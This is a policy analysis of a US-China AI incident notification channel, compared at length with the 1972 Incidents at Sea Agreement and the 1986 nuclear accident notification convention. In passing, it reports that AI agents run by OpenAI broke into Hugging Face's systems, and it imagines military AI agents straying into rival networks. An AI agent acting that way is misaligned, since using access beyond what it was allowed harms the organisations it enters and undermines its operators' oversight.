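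Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Several reports afterwards claimed that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from Trump's interview with NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report, Trump described a strong shared interest in superintelligence and a shared view that at least minimum guardrails would be good, which falls short of an agreement to adopt any. Trump also acknowledged that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

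The official Chinese account gives the claim no further support. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the State Council, reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It lists no agreed guardrails and does not mention the dialogue or the channel. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, so Chinese officials were willing to announce a joint decision when they thought they had made one.

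A second claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all military AI. Xi's reported remark about human control is compatible with it but does not mention the armed forces. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" might mean that an officer must approve every strike or only that one must have approved the software beforehand.

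### Did the November dialogue take place?

No public report up to early December shows that the AI dialogue met separately in November. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may instead have met without announcing it, or they may have postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which reporters expect to be their fourth meeting of the year.

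The channel's status is equally uncertain. Neither government appears to have announced that it is open, and there is no public report of a message passing through it. The lack of an announcement is the stronger evidence, because governments usually publicise the opening of a crisis line to reassure people but might well keep an individual message secret. The most likely explanation is that the channel was not yet working. If so, notice of an AI accident in early December would have gone through ordinary diplomatic contacts, much as it would have before the summit.

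### Supporters and doubters

Supporters of the agreement value it more for the contacts it may create than for its terms. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and ways of managing crises suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". On this view, the arrangement should outlast the personal warmth between Trump and Xi.

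Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published the article hours before the White House released its text, when it still seemed that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Their argument has some merit, because officials who already exchange routine messages about minor faults would at least know whom to contact and what a normal message looks like. A hotline alone doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer, as the Chinese military showed when it refused an American hotline call during the balloon crisis of 2023. By October, experts at a Brookings event in Washington were discussing practical ways to run the talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

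The first reason for doubt is that the two sides had to give up little. The Associated Press judged that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and Trump said at the time that new guardrails might endanger American leadership in AI. In November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders in its headline. An incident channel survived this disagreement because it restricts nobody's research. Trump could accept it while opposing regulation, and Xi could present it as the cooperation that China had asked for. The channel was easy to announce, so the announcement reveals little about whether either leader would order officials to send an embarrassing message.

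### Chips, copying and the risk of suspension

The channel also depends on relations between two countries for which AI is a main area of rivalry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, BigGo Finance reported. The meeting went ahead anyway, which suggests that Bessent's separation of chips from incidents was holding, at least among leaders. It may hold less well among the officials who write the messages. A Chinese official who reports that a new model has shown a dangerous ability must expect American officials to ask which chips trained it and to cite the answer when they argue for tighter controls.

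Disputes over *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, create a similar difficulty. The American accusation against Moonshot in July began one such dispute. A useful account of why a Chinese model had misbehaved might have to describe how its developer trained it, and Washington could treat that description as evidence in the distillation dispute. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to send a shorter and less useful message, or none. A promise by both sides not to use incident messages in trade or distillation disputes might help, but there is no public sign of one.

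Placing the AI talks within the trade consultations gives them regular meetings and senior negotiators who know each other, but it could also expose them to the next quarrel over tariffs. The trade truce runs only until January 2027 unless the two governments extend it, as they have said they intend to. Beijing has cut off security talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen in the same conversation as AI safety. The September texts do not commit either government to keeping the AI channel open if other talks stop.

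## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and does it fit AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Under it, their warships and military aircraft followed common rules when they met on or over the high seas, and the two navies promised to inform each other about collisions. The two countries kept this channel open through worse quarrels than the tariff disputes that could interrupt the AI talks. The agreement is a good model for AI incidents that both governments can see, such as a collision involving an uncrewed boat, but a poor one for failures inside a laboratory.

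### Collisions and mock attacks

In the first fifteen years after the Second World War, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mainly in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes across it. More than 200 American airmen were lost in air incidents, according to one account cited in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012).

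During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that sailed every ocean, and its encounters with the US navy became dangerous. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how American and Soviet crews routinely steered at each other to see who would turn first, bumped hulls, flew low over ships and shone searchlights onto bridges. They also aimed guns, or the radar that guides weapons, at ships they had no orders to attack. The crew being targeted could not easily tell a mock attack from the start of a real one.

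Some of these contests led to collisions or crashes. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights off an American aircraft carrier. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to the carrier USS Essex several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board.

Washington had proposed talks that March, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason both sides wanted an agreement. Air incidents had usually involved a few planes in known places, with pilots under constant control from the ground. At sea, large groups of ships operated close together anywhere in the world, and a clash between two ships could draw in the others before leaders could intervene. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that naval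 leaders in Moscow worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill for such encounters.

Two other conditions helped. By 1970 the Soviet navy was watching American forces much as the Americans watched it, so each side had vulnerable surveillance ships to protect. Political relations were also improving. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention.

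### What the agreement required

Article II required captains to strictly follow the international rules for preventing collisions. Article III set more specific rules for ships, which *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises with extracts. Ships operating near each other had to stay well clear and could not manoeuvre in ways that hindered the other side's formations. Surveillance ships could still follow the other navy, but only at a distance that avoided any risk of collision and without "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they were watching. The agreement banned simulated attacks, including aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Captains also could not launch objects towards those ships or shine lights on their bridges.

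Article IV set similar rules for aircraft. Pilots had to approach the other side's ships and planes with great caution. They could not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.

Several provisions were meant to make intentions clear. Ships had to signal what they were doing, including when they were about to launch or land aircraft, and to warn other vessels when submarines were exercising nearby. In the agreement's first year, the two navies created a set of signals so that captains without a common language could understand each other. Article VI required each side to broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned activity that would endanger ships or aircraft.

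Article VII required the two sides to exchange "appropriate information" after collisions, incidents that caused damage and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. The US Navy passed its information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy went through the American attaché in Moscow. The attachés were naval officers posted to embassies, so they understood ships and could reach their own admirals directly.

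The agreement also required the two sides to review it within a year and at least annually after that. The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. Other countries copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow.

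Most of the 1972 agreement consists of rules of conduct, with a short clause on notification. The rules made notifications easier to use, because an officer who received a report of a close pass could compare it with a standard both navies had accepted and could complain at the yearly review. The AI channel announced in September 2026 has no published rules on conduct or notification.

### Why the agreement set no fixed distances

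The term "well clear" does not specify a distance. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft, but the Americans insisted on general standards of conduct. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the agreement became possible only when the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question. They created a committee to study whether fixed distances would work in practice.

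The Americans had good reason to resist a fixed distance, which would have limited how closely they could watch Soviet ships. Pedrozo fears that China would use the same demand to push American surveillance away from its coast altogether. Moscow and Washington still had not settled the matter in 2016, when a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet complained that the agreement specified no distance of approach. Moss suggests that fixed distances might now be worth having, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and captains have little time to interpret a general phrase when deciding whether a fast, low-flying jet is hostile.

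The case shows that two rivals can leave an important threshold vague and still have a workable agreement. This would be harder with AI. Captains on both sides had trained in the same rules of the road and had a rough shared sense of good seamanship. AI developers have no comparable tradition, so if two governments agreed to report "serious" AI failures, their officials would have much less shared experience for interpreting the word.

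### How the navies used it

The officers who ran the first reviews tried hard to keep them from looking like espionage. Before the 1973 meeting in Washington, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told his staff to be completely honest and to take no interest in secrets, "because we are not on any intelligence missions". Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, recounts that the airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When the Soviet admiral asked where it was, Weinel falsely replied that the Americans were still searching it. The admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. He evidently expected his hosts to spy on him and was willing to work with them anyway.

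The agreement faced a harder test in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officers protested to the Soviet attaché that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) reports that the American delegation went to Moscow as planned but declined lavish social events outside the capital, while its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

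In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and according to the American commander in the Pacific, the harassment stopped. The Soviet side was conciliatory at the next review. In 1985 the US defense secretary delayed the review by six months after an American officer was killed in East Germany, but the two navies met that November.

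The reviews also changed ordinary practice. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a yearly meeting. After the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, the Americans changed the way they did it.

Secrecy seems to have helped. American officers had a stamp that marked review documents for American and Soviet eyes only. A diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute about Chinese encounters quotes this recollection and contrasts it with the present, when each side publishes footage of the other's bad behaviour. A Chinese admiral would find it hard to admit a pilot's mistake after millions of people had watched the American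 video of it.

The Soviet navy also had a selfish reason to protect the agreement. No other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart, and this raised the navy's standing at home. If running an AI notification channel gave officials similar prestige, they might defend the channel when others in their government wanted to suspend it.

### Did incidents fall?

Incidents at sea probably fell after the agreement, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 study, and Winkler writes that incidents dropped substantially in its first decade. Pedrozo writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He took these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain who counted the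 incidents or what qualified as one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman described the frequency as "way down" in 1985, but he gave no number and was speaking as head of one of the two navies.

Even if the figure of 40 is right, the agreement may not deserve all the credit. Redden and Saunders report a marked drop in maritime incidents from late 1968 through 1969, well before the agreement, followed by a rise in 1970. The number could evidently change a lot without formal rules. Relations also improved in the early 1970s for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

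Counts of this kind depend on captains reporting incidents, which they often don't do. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its forces that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, and that the gaps weakened the American position at the yearly consultations. Winkler's 2017 book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. The list is valuable, but it includes only known cases, so it can't supply a reliable yearly rate.

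There is better evidence that the agreement helped in particular crises. In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean while their allies fought each other, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between the two navies. The protests of 1983 are also direct evidence, because one side complained through the agreed procedure and, by American accounts, the other changed its behaviour.

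### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed two American warships, the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron, off the Crimean Peninsula. The American ships had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, in order to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass. The United States held that its warships had a right of *innocent passage*, which lets ships cross another country's coastal waters if they do nothing hostile.

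Sharing information could not have prevented the collisions, because both navies knew exactly where the ships were and what they were doing, and the Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered the high seas, while this dispute was over coastal waters. The two governments resolved it nineteen months later in a separate joint statement, in which the Soviet Union accepted that warships could pass through without notice or permission.

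A similar dispute could arise with AI if one government believes its agents may lawfully scan a rival's public networks and the rival regards this as an attack. Telling the rival that the scan was routine would not settle the dispute. Notification works best when both sides agree that the event should not have happened.

### Why the model travelled poorly to China

The United States and China signed their own maritime agreement in January 1998. It created regular consultations on safety but lacked the detailed rules of the 1972 agreement. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. Redden and Saunders found that American officers wanted practical procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while their Chinese counterparts used the meetings to discuss broader political and military issues.

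Detailed rules followed in 2014. In April, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a common set of signals for unplanned encounters. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters that reused the 1972 agreement's language on simulated attacks. The two countries added rules for aircraft in 2015.

Risky encounters continued. CNN's *US Navy has had 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with China* cites American military records showing 18 such encounters with Chinese forces since 2016 and only one with Russian forces. The comparison makes the Russian agreement look better than it was, because the figures came from a Pacific Fleet spokesman and Russian jets made some of their most dangerous passes of those years over the Baltic and Black seas. The Washington Times (2023) later reported a more troubling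 Pentagon count of over 180 risky Chinese encounters with American aircraft in about two years.

The main reason is that China objects to the American surveillance itself. A coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources in its *exclusive economic zone*, which can extend 200 nautical miles from shore. China argues that it may also restrict foreign military activity there, and the United States disagrees. Rules that make close encounters safer would also make American surveillance easier. Redden and Saunders describe Chinese harassment as a way to reduce surveillance by making it riskier and more burdensome. They cite a Chinese officer who told Americans that national security matters even more to China than the safety of its own personnel. Procedures like these did not prevent a fatal collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane in 2001.

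The Soviet navy had much more to gain in 1972 because it was conducting the same kind of surveillance near American coasts and fleets. China had no comparable operations near the United States when Redden and Saunders wrote in 2012, but they expected its interests to change as its navy grew and operated farther from home.

The form of the agreements caused two further problems. First, a deal between navies covers only navies, but Pedrozo points out that between 2005 and 2009 most harassment of American ships and aircraft came from Chinese civilian agencies, and in 2009 from fishing and cargo vessels. Second, in the Chinese case the defence ministries signed only on their own behalf, whereas the 1972 signatories acted for their whole governments. The Naval Institute article on Chinese encounters suggests that this makes it easier for China's leaders to order the military to break off contact,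 which they usually do over Taiwan.

An AI incident channel that connected only the two militaries would miss accidents at private companies such as OpenAI, just as a navy agreement missed the fishing boats. The Chinese objection to surveillance could also return. If Washington proposed a quick procedure for reporting AI agents that had strayed into Chinese government networks, Beijing might suspect that the procedure would make American spying safer, because Washington could describe any agent China caught as an accident. And if Chinese developers have fewer serious accidents to explain than American developers, as Huawei's Eric Xu has suggested they might, Beijing would gain less from a procedure for excusing them.

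### A proposal for autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the 1972 model to AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems that operate without direct human control, especially in the air and at sea. The agreement was meant to lower the risk of such a system accidentally starting a conflict, and to reduce doubt about whether a human had intended the system's actions.

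Much of the agreement would carry over easily. Its rules on keeping clear and not aiming weapons could apply to an uncrewed American patrol boat as they do to a crewed ship, and the boat could use a light or radio signal to show the captain of a nearby Chinese frigate that nobody is aboard. If the boat turned across the frigate's bow and hit it, the US Navy could report whether the boat had been following an order or had malfunctioned.

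A report about the AI-controlled patrol boat would be harder to believe than one about a human pilot. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish the man responsible, and the Americans could watch how Soviet pilots flew afterwards. The patrol boat's fault may lie in software that the US Navy would not want to show anyone, because it might reveal how its boats recognise and avoid other ships. Chinese officers could still watch over time whether the boats stopped turning across their path, which would be reasonable evidence that someone had fixed the fault.

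No such agreement exists between the United States and China. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to be able to detect unintended behaviour in their systems and switch those systems off, but it has no provision for telling a rival when such behaviour has occurred.

### Which AI incidents resemble a collision at sea?

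When two ships collided, both crews saw it. By the time an American attaché received a Soviet report of a collision, the US Navy already knew when and where it had happened and which ships were involved. The report added the other captain's explanation and perhaps an admission of fault. It revealed little about Soviet capabilities that the Americans could not have seen from their own decks. An honest report therefore did little harm to the side that made it, and lying was risky because the other navy had its own witnesses and radar records.

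The agreement required the two sides to exchange information only about incidents between them. If a Soviet submarine had caught fire alone in the Atlantic, Moscow would not have had to tell Washington.

The United States had pressed for safety rules on the surface, but Smith notes that, at American insistence, the agreement set no rules for one submarine meeting another. Submarines are valuable because the other side does not know where they are, and an honest report of an underwater near-miss would reveal that a submarine had been there. The United States preferred having no rules to exposing its secrets, even though the danger of a collision was real. In February 1992, an American nuclear submarine on a covert mission collided with a Russian one near Murmansk.

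A contained AI event is more like the submarine than the surface ship, because a notice would reveal something the rival had not seen. The rival would have no independent record to check the notice against. The success of the 1972 agreement is therefore almost no evidence that states would report such events honestly, or at all.

The 1972 agreement best fits attack-like events, especially those caused by military systems. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on dangerous military activities, which Raynova also summarises, fits some of these events even better. If one side detected harmful interference with its command and control networks, it could inform the other, which had to end the interference quickly if it found that its own activities were the cause. The same procedure would suit the army whose AI agent accidentally enters the network behind a rival's air-defence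 radars. The rival would ask about something it had already seen, and the army would check its records and stop it without having to explain how the agent works.

The procedure depends on the victim knowing whom to ask. A warship's nationality is usually obvious, but Hugging Face spent several days studying an intrusion without knowing OpenAI's agents were responsible. An AI version would need to let a government ask "Is this yours?" before it had proof, and give the other government time to search. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, offers a possible timetable. A state worried about unusual military activity can request an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. OpenAI needed longer than that in July to recognise its own agents, so a government might have to reply at first that it was still searching.

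The 1972 agreement is a poorer fit for cross-border AI accidents caused by companies. The victim can see the damage, as at sea, but the accident may not have involved either side's armed forces, and the government asked about it may have to find out which of many companies ran the AI agent. The agreement relied on each navy being able to question its own captains. An AI failure that never leaves the laboratory is closer to an accident inside a nuclear reactor, for which states agreed a notification convention in 1986.

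## What did Chernobyl and the 1986 notification convention change?

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn others when an accident under its jurisdiction may send dangerous radioactive material across their borders. Governments drafted it in four weeks in the summer of 1986, after Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl disaster before Moscow disclosed it. It also requires every member to keep a contact point open day and night. States could accept the new duty to notify fairly easily, because other countries can usually detect a large release anyway. The convention requires much less when an accident's effects stay within one country or when it involves a weapon, and many of the AI failures that would most worry a rival would also stay within one country.

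### From the explosion to the announcement

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Moscow announced the accident at 9 p.m. on Monday, nearly 68 hours later.

Parts of the Soviet government knew much sooner. In July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met to discuss the disaster. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the notes of that meeting, records that Mikhail Gorbachev asked why the leadership had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. Yuri Izrael, who ran the state's monitoring network, replied that Ukraine's government had received a first report at 11:20 on the Saturday morning and full data the next day. The party chief in neighbouring Belarus objected that his republic had received nothing. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, admitted that the country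 had no system for urgent radiation warnings, so secrecy was only part of the problem.

An employee's shoes set off a detector at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power plant at about 7:30 on Monday morning, according to the Kyiv Post. Managers suspected a leak from their own reactors and sent about 800 people away. The national radiation protection institute heard at about 10 a.m., and its report, *Chernobyl* (1986), describes the next three hours. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also reported high readings, and so did Finland and Denmark. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran air samplers built to detect nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists could tell from the proportions of radioactive substances on a filter from Stockholm that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Wind records showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union.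 By about 1 p.m. the scientists had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

Scandinavian officials demanded an explanation from Moscow but received denials for six hours, Time reported. A Soviet newsreader then read a four-sentence statement naming the power station and admitting that the accident had damaged a reactor. The statement did not include when the accident had happened, what had escaped or where the cloud was heading.

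Outsiders assumed that many people had died. One Western diplomat told UPI (1986) that the statement "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high". The Soviet Union later reported 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers, far fewer than some rumours had claimed. The silence also disrupted work at Forsmark, where managers spent the morning evacuating a plant that had nothing wrong with it.

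### What the Soviet experts disclosed in Vienna

By August the Soviet government had become much more open. It sent 28 specialists, led by the chemist Valery Legasov, to a review meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called their report "very frank".

The Soviet experts explained that the reactor had a *positive void coefficient*, meaning the nuclear reaction sped up when steam replaced water in the core, so a power surge could reinforce itself. They described how operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods during a badly planned test and switched off safety systems. They also estimated how much radioactive material had escaped and shared medical findings on 203 people with acute radiation sickness. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on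 the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) records a general feeling that the meeting had exceeded expectations.

But the delegation left out a dangerous flaw in the emergency shutdown system. Control rods slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In this design, graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a fully raised rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction there. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the IAEA's safety advisers judged that this effect may well have been the decisive factor in the explosion.

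Soviet engineers had found the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. Shcherbina described it to the Politburo on 3 July 1986. Legasov, who led the delegation to Vienna, spoke at the same session, so he almost certainly knew about the flaw when he went. The Soviet account also included a claim that the rules had forbidden operators to run the reactor for long at very low power, but the advisers later established that no such rule existed at the time. Both the omission and the false claim shifted blame from the reactor's designers to its operators.

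The omission lasted about a year. The Soviet data were detailed enough for foreign analysts to model the accident, and some could not reproduce the surge from the causes the delegation had given. They suggested that the control rods were the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in 1987. In 1992 the advisers shifted their emphasis from the operators' mistakes to the reactor's design, and called it "reprehensible" that the flaw had gone uncorrected for so long.

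Meanwhile, partial openness had served Moscow well. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017) reproduces a British telegram from Vienna that praised "serious and well-prepared presentations". In September the IAEA's member states formally thanked the Soviet experts. According to the IAEA's record, one delegate at that session complained about the early delay but credited the Soviet Union for the large amount of information it had provided in August.

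The audience in Vienna had reason to accept the Soviet account, because blaming careless operators and an unusual design made Western nuclear power look safer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while stressing how much their own reactors differed from Chernobyl's. Intelligence analysts reading a rival's notice about an AI failure would have no such reason to accept it. They would be more likely to use the sender's own data to work out what was missing, as the foreign modellers did.

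### Why governments agreed so quickly

Experts from 62 countries began drafting the convention on 21 July 1986 and finished on 15 August, ten days before the Soviet delegation presented its findings. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the text on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

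The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already published on reporting accidents that might cross borders. The American expert observed in the drafting record, the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), that political will had been missing. Chernobyl gave governments that will. Italy's expert warned that his government would find it hard to go on developing nuclear power without public support, and other countries with reactors had the same worry. The convention also had no financial implications, which Brazil's expert welcomed.

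Governments could also sign quickly because the text left some of the hardest questions open. It did not define how serious a release had to be before a state had to report it, and it made reporting weapons accidents voluntary. Only three states had to consent before it took effect.

The United States and China announced their AI channel about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a frightening accident may have helped there too. But they had no agreed guidelines on AI accidents to turn into a treaty, and their two summit statements contain far less than the 1986 convention.

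### What the convention requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as published by the Centre for International Law, addresses all five points on which the public record of the US-China channel contains little or nothing.

| Point | The convention's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, where the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
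| Operators | Authorities and contact points that each state names in advance, available continuously |
| Deadlines | A first notice "forthwith" and further information "promptly" |
| Content | At first, the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location; then the facility, the known or assumed cause, the material released, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and a forecast |
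| Confidentiality | Recipients may use the further information freely, unless the sender provides it in confidence |

A state can send its notice directly to the countries at risk or through the IAEA, which must pass it on. It must report accidents at private companies' facilities as well as its own, so private ownership of a reactor does not excuse silence. An AI agreement would need the same rule for developers such as OpenAI or Moonshot.

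The convention also allows for early mistakes. A state needs to supply only the information it has at the time, may report an "assumed" cause and must send updates at suitable intervals. States that may be affected can ask questions, and the notifying state must answer promptly, as far as it reasonably can. Similar rules for AI would let a government correct its first report without seeming to admit it had lied.

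The required information is meant only to help other countries reduce the harm to their own people. Milk inspectors in Sweden, for example, needed to know how much iodine and caesium was coming, but not how the control rods were designed. The American expert approved of this limit, and it probably made the convention easier for states with secret technology to accept. It also means that, had the convention existed in April 1986, the Soviet government could have followed it and warned its neighbours properly while still hiding the flaw it later concealed in Vienna.

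The trigger for notification is the convention's weakest part. A release that crosses a border creates a duty to notify only if it could matter for safety in another state, and the country that had the accident makes that judgement first. Italy's expert objected that a government should have to notify until it was clear that the accident would not affect anyone else. Austria asked for a common definition of "radiological safety significance", and Sweden's expert suggested that neighbours could agree precise trigger levels in bilateral treaties. The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. A state that disputes another's conduct can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, but any member may opt out of those procedures when it joins.

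### The exception for nuclear weapons

The drafters argued until their last day over whether the convention should cover nuclear weapons. Iran had proposed including weapons and weapons tests, and China, Ireland, Greece and others wanted the convention to cover every kind of nuclear accident. Until the second-to-last day, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference, "implicit or explicit", to nuclear weapons activities on national security grounds.

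The compromise became Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not require them to report. Sweden accepted it "only with the greatest reluctance". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China indicated that they would voluntarily report weapons accidents if the effects might cross a border. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a 1971 agreement on accidents with nuclear weapons.

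The convention's mandatory duty to report accidents covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships and submarines. Austria's expert noted with satisfaction that only weapons and their tests were left out. Governments with large military programmes therefore accepted a duty to report some military accidents, but not those involving their most secret devices. They might draw a similar line for AI by agreeing to report accidents with logistics or surveillance systems, but not with AI-guided weapons.

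### How states have used it

States often tell the IAEA about small events. Its newsletter, *EPR Insights Edition 13*, lists a Spanish alert that endangered nobody, a safe shutdown in Slovenia after an earthquake, and an event at a Finnish plant one day after an emergency exercise. States lose little by sending these messages, and their officials get practice.

States have notified under the mandatory article much less often. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. Even then, Japan supplied its information under the voluntary Article 3, according to the IAEA (2011). It is hard to find any case of a state formally invoking the mandatory article.

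A more troubling case began in early October 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The levels were harmless, with the highest reading, in Romania, at about 0.18 becquerels per cubic metre of air (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Olivier Masson and colleagues pooled more than a thousand measurements in a 2019 paper. They estimated that the source had released about 250 trillion becquerels in late September, and traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's own weather service had reported in November 2017 that contamination at Argayash, near Mayak, had reached 986 times the previous month's level. The state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied any accident at its facilities, and no government has accepted responsibility.

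If Mayak was the source, Russia may still not have broken the convention. It could argue that the release never threatened anyone's health abroad and so created no duty to notify. Italy's expert had identified this loophole in 1986.

Two years later, on 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five Rosatom employees. Russia's weather service reported that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to between 4 and 16 times the normal level. American officials later concluded that the accident happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

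In the following days, several Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called sharing such data "entirely voluntary", and a spokesperson for the test-ban organisation agreed that it was not binding, according to Good Morning America. The early notification convention probably did not help either, because the accident involved a secret weapon and nobody found a dangerous release outside Russia. The rules mostly did not cover this accident, even though a rival would have been very interested in it.

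### What monitoring can and cannot reveal

Independent monitoring makes a large radioactive release very hard to hide. On 28 April 1986, Swedish scientists narrowed the source to a short list of reactors less than six hours after finding contamination on a shoe. Tracing the ruthenium release in 2017 took longer, but researchers in many countries could compare measurements and check one another's work, so a false denial from Moscow could not hide the release.

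Monitoring is less effective at identifying causes. The 2017 measurements could point to a region and suggest that someone had been processing fuel, but they could not show what equipment had failed or who had made a mistake, and they could not force anyone to admit responsibility. States can also switch off the stations on their own soil, as Russia appears to have done in 2019, although the gap in the data attracted attention.

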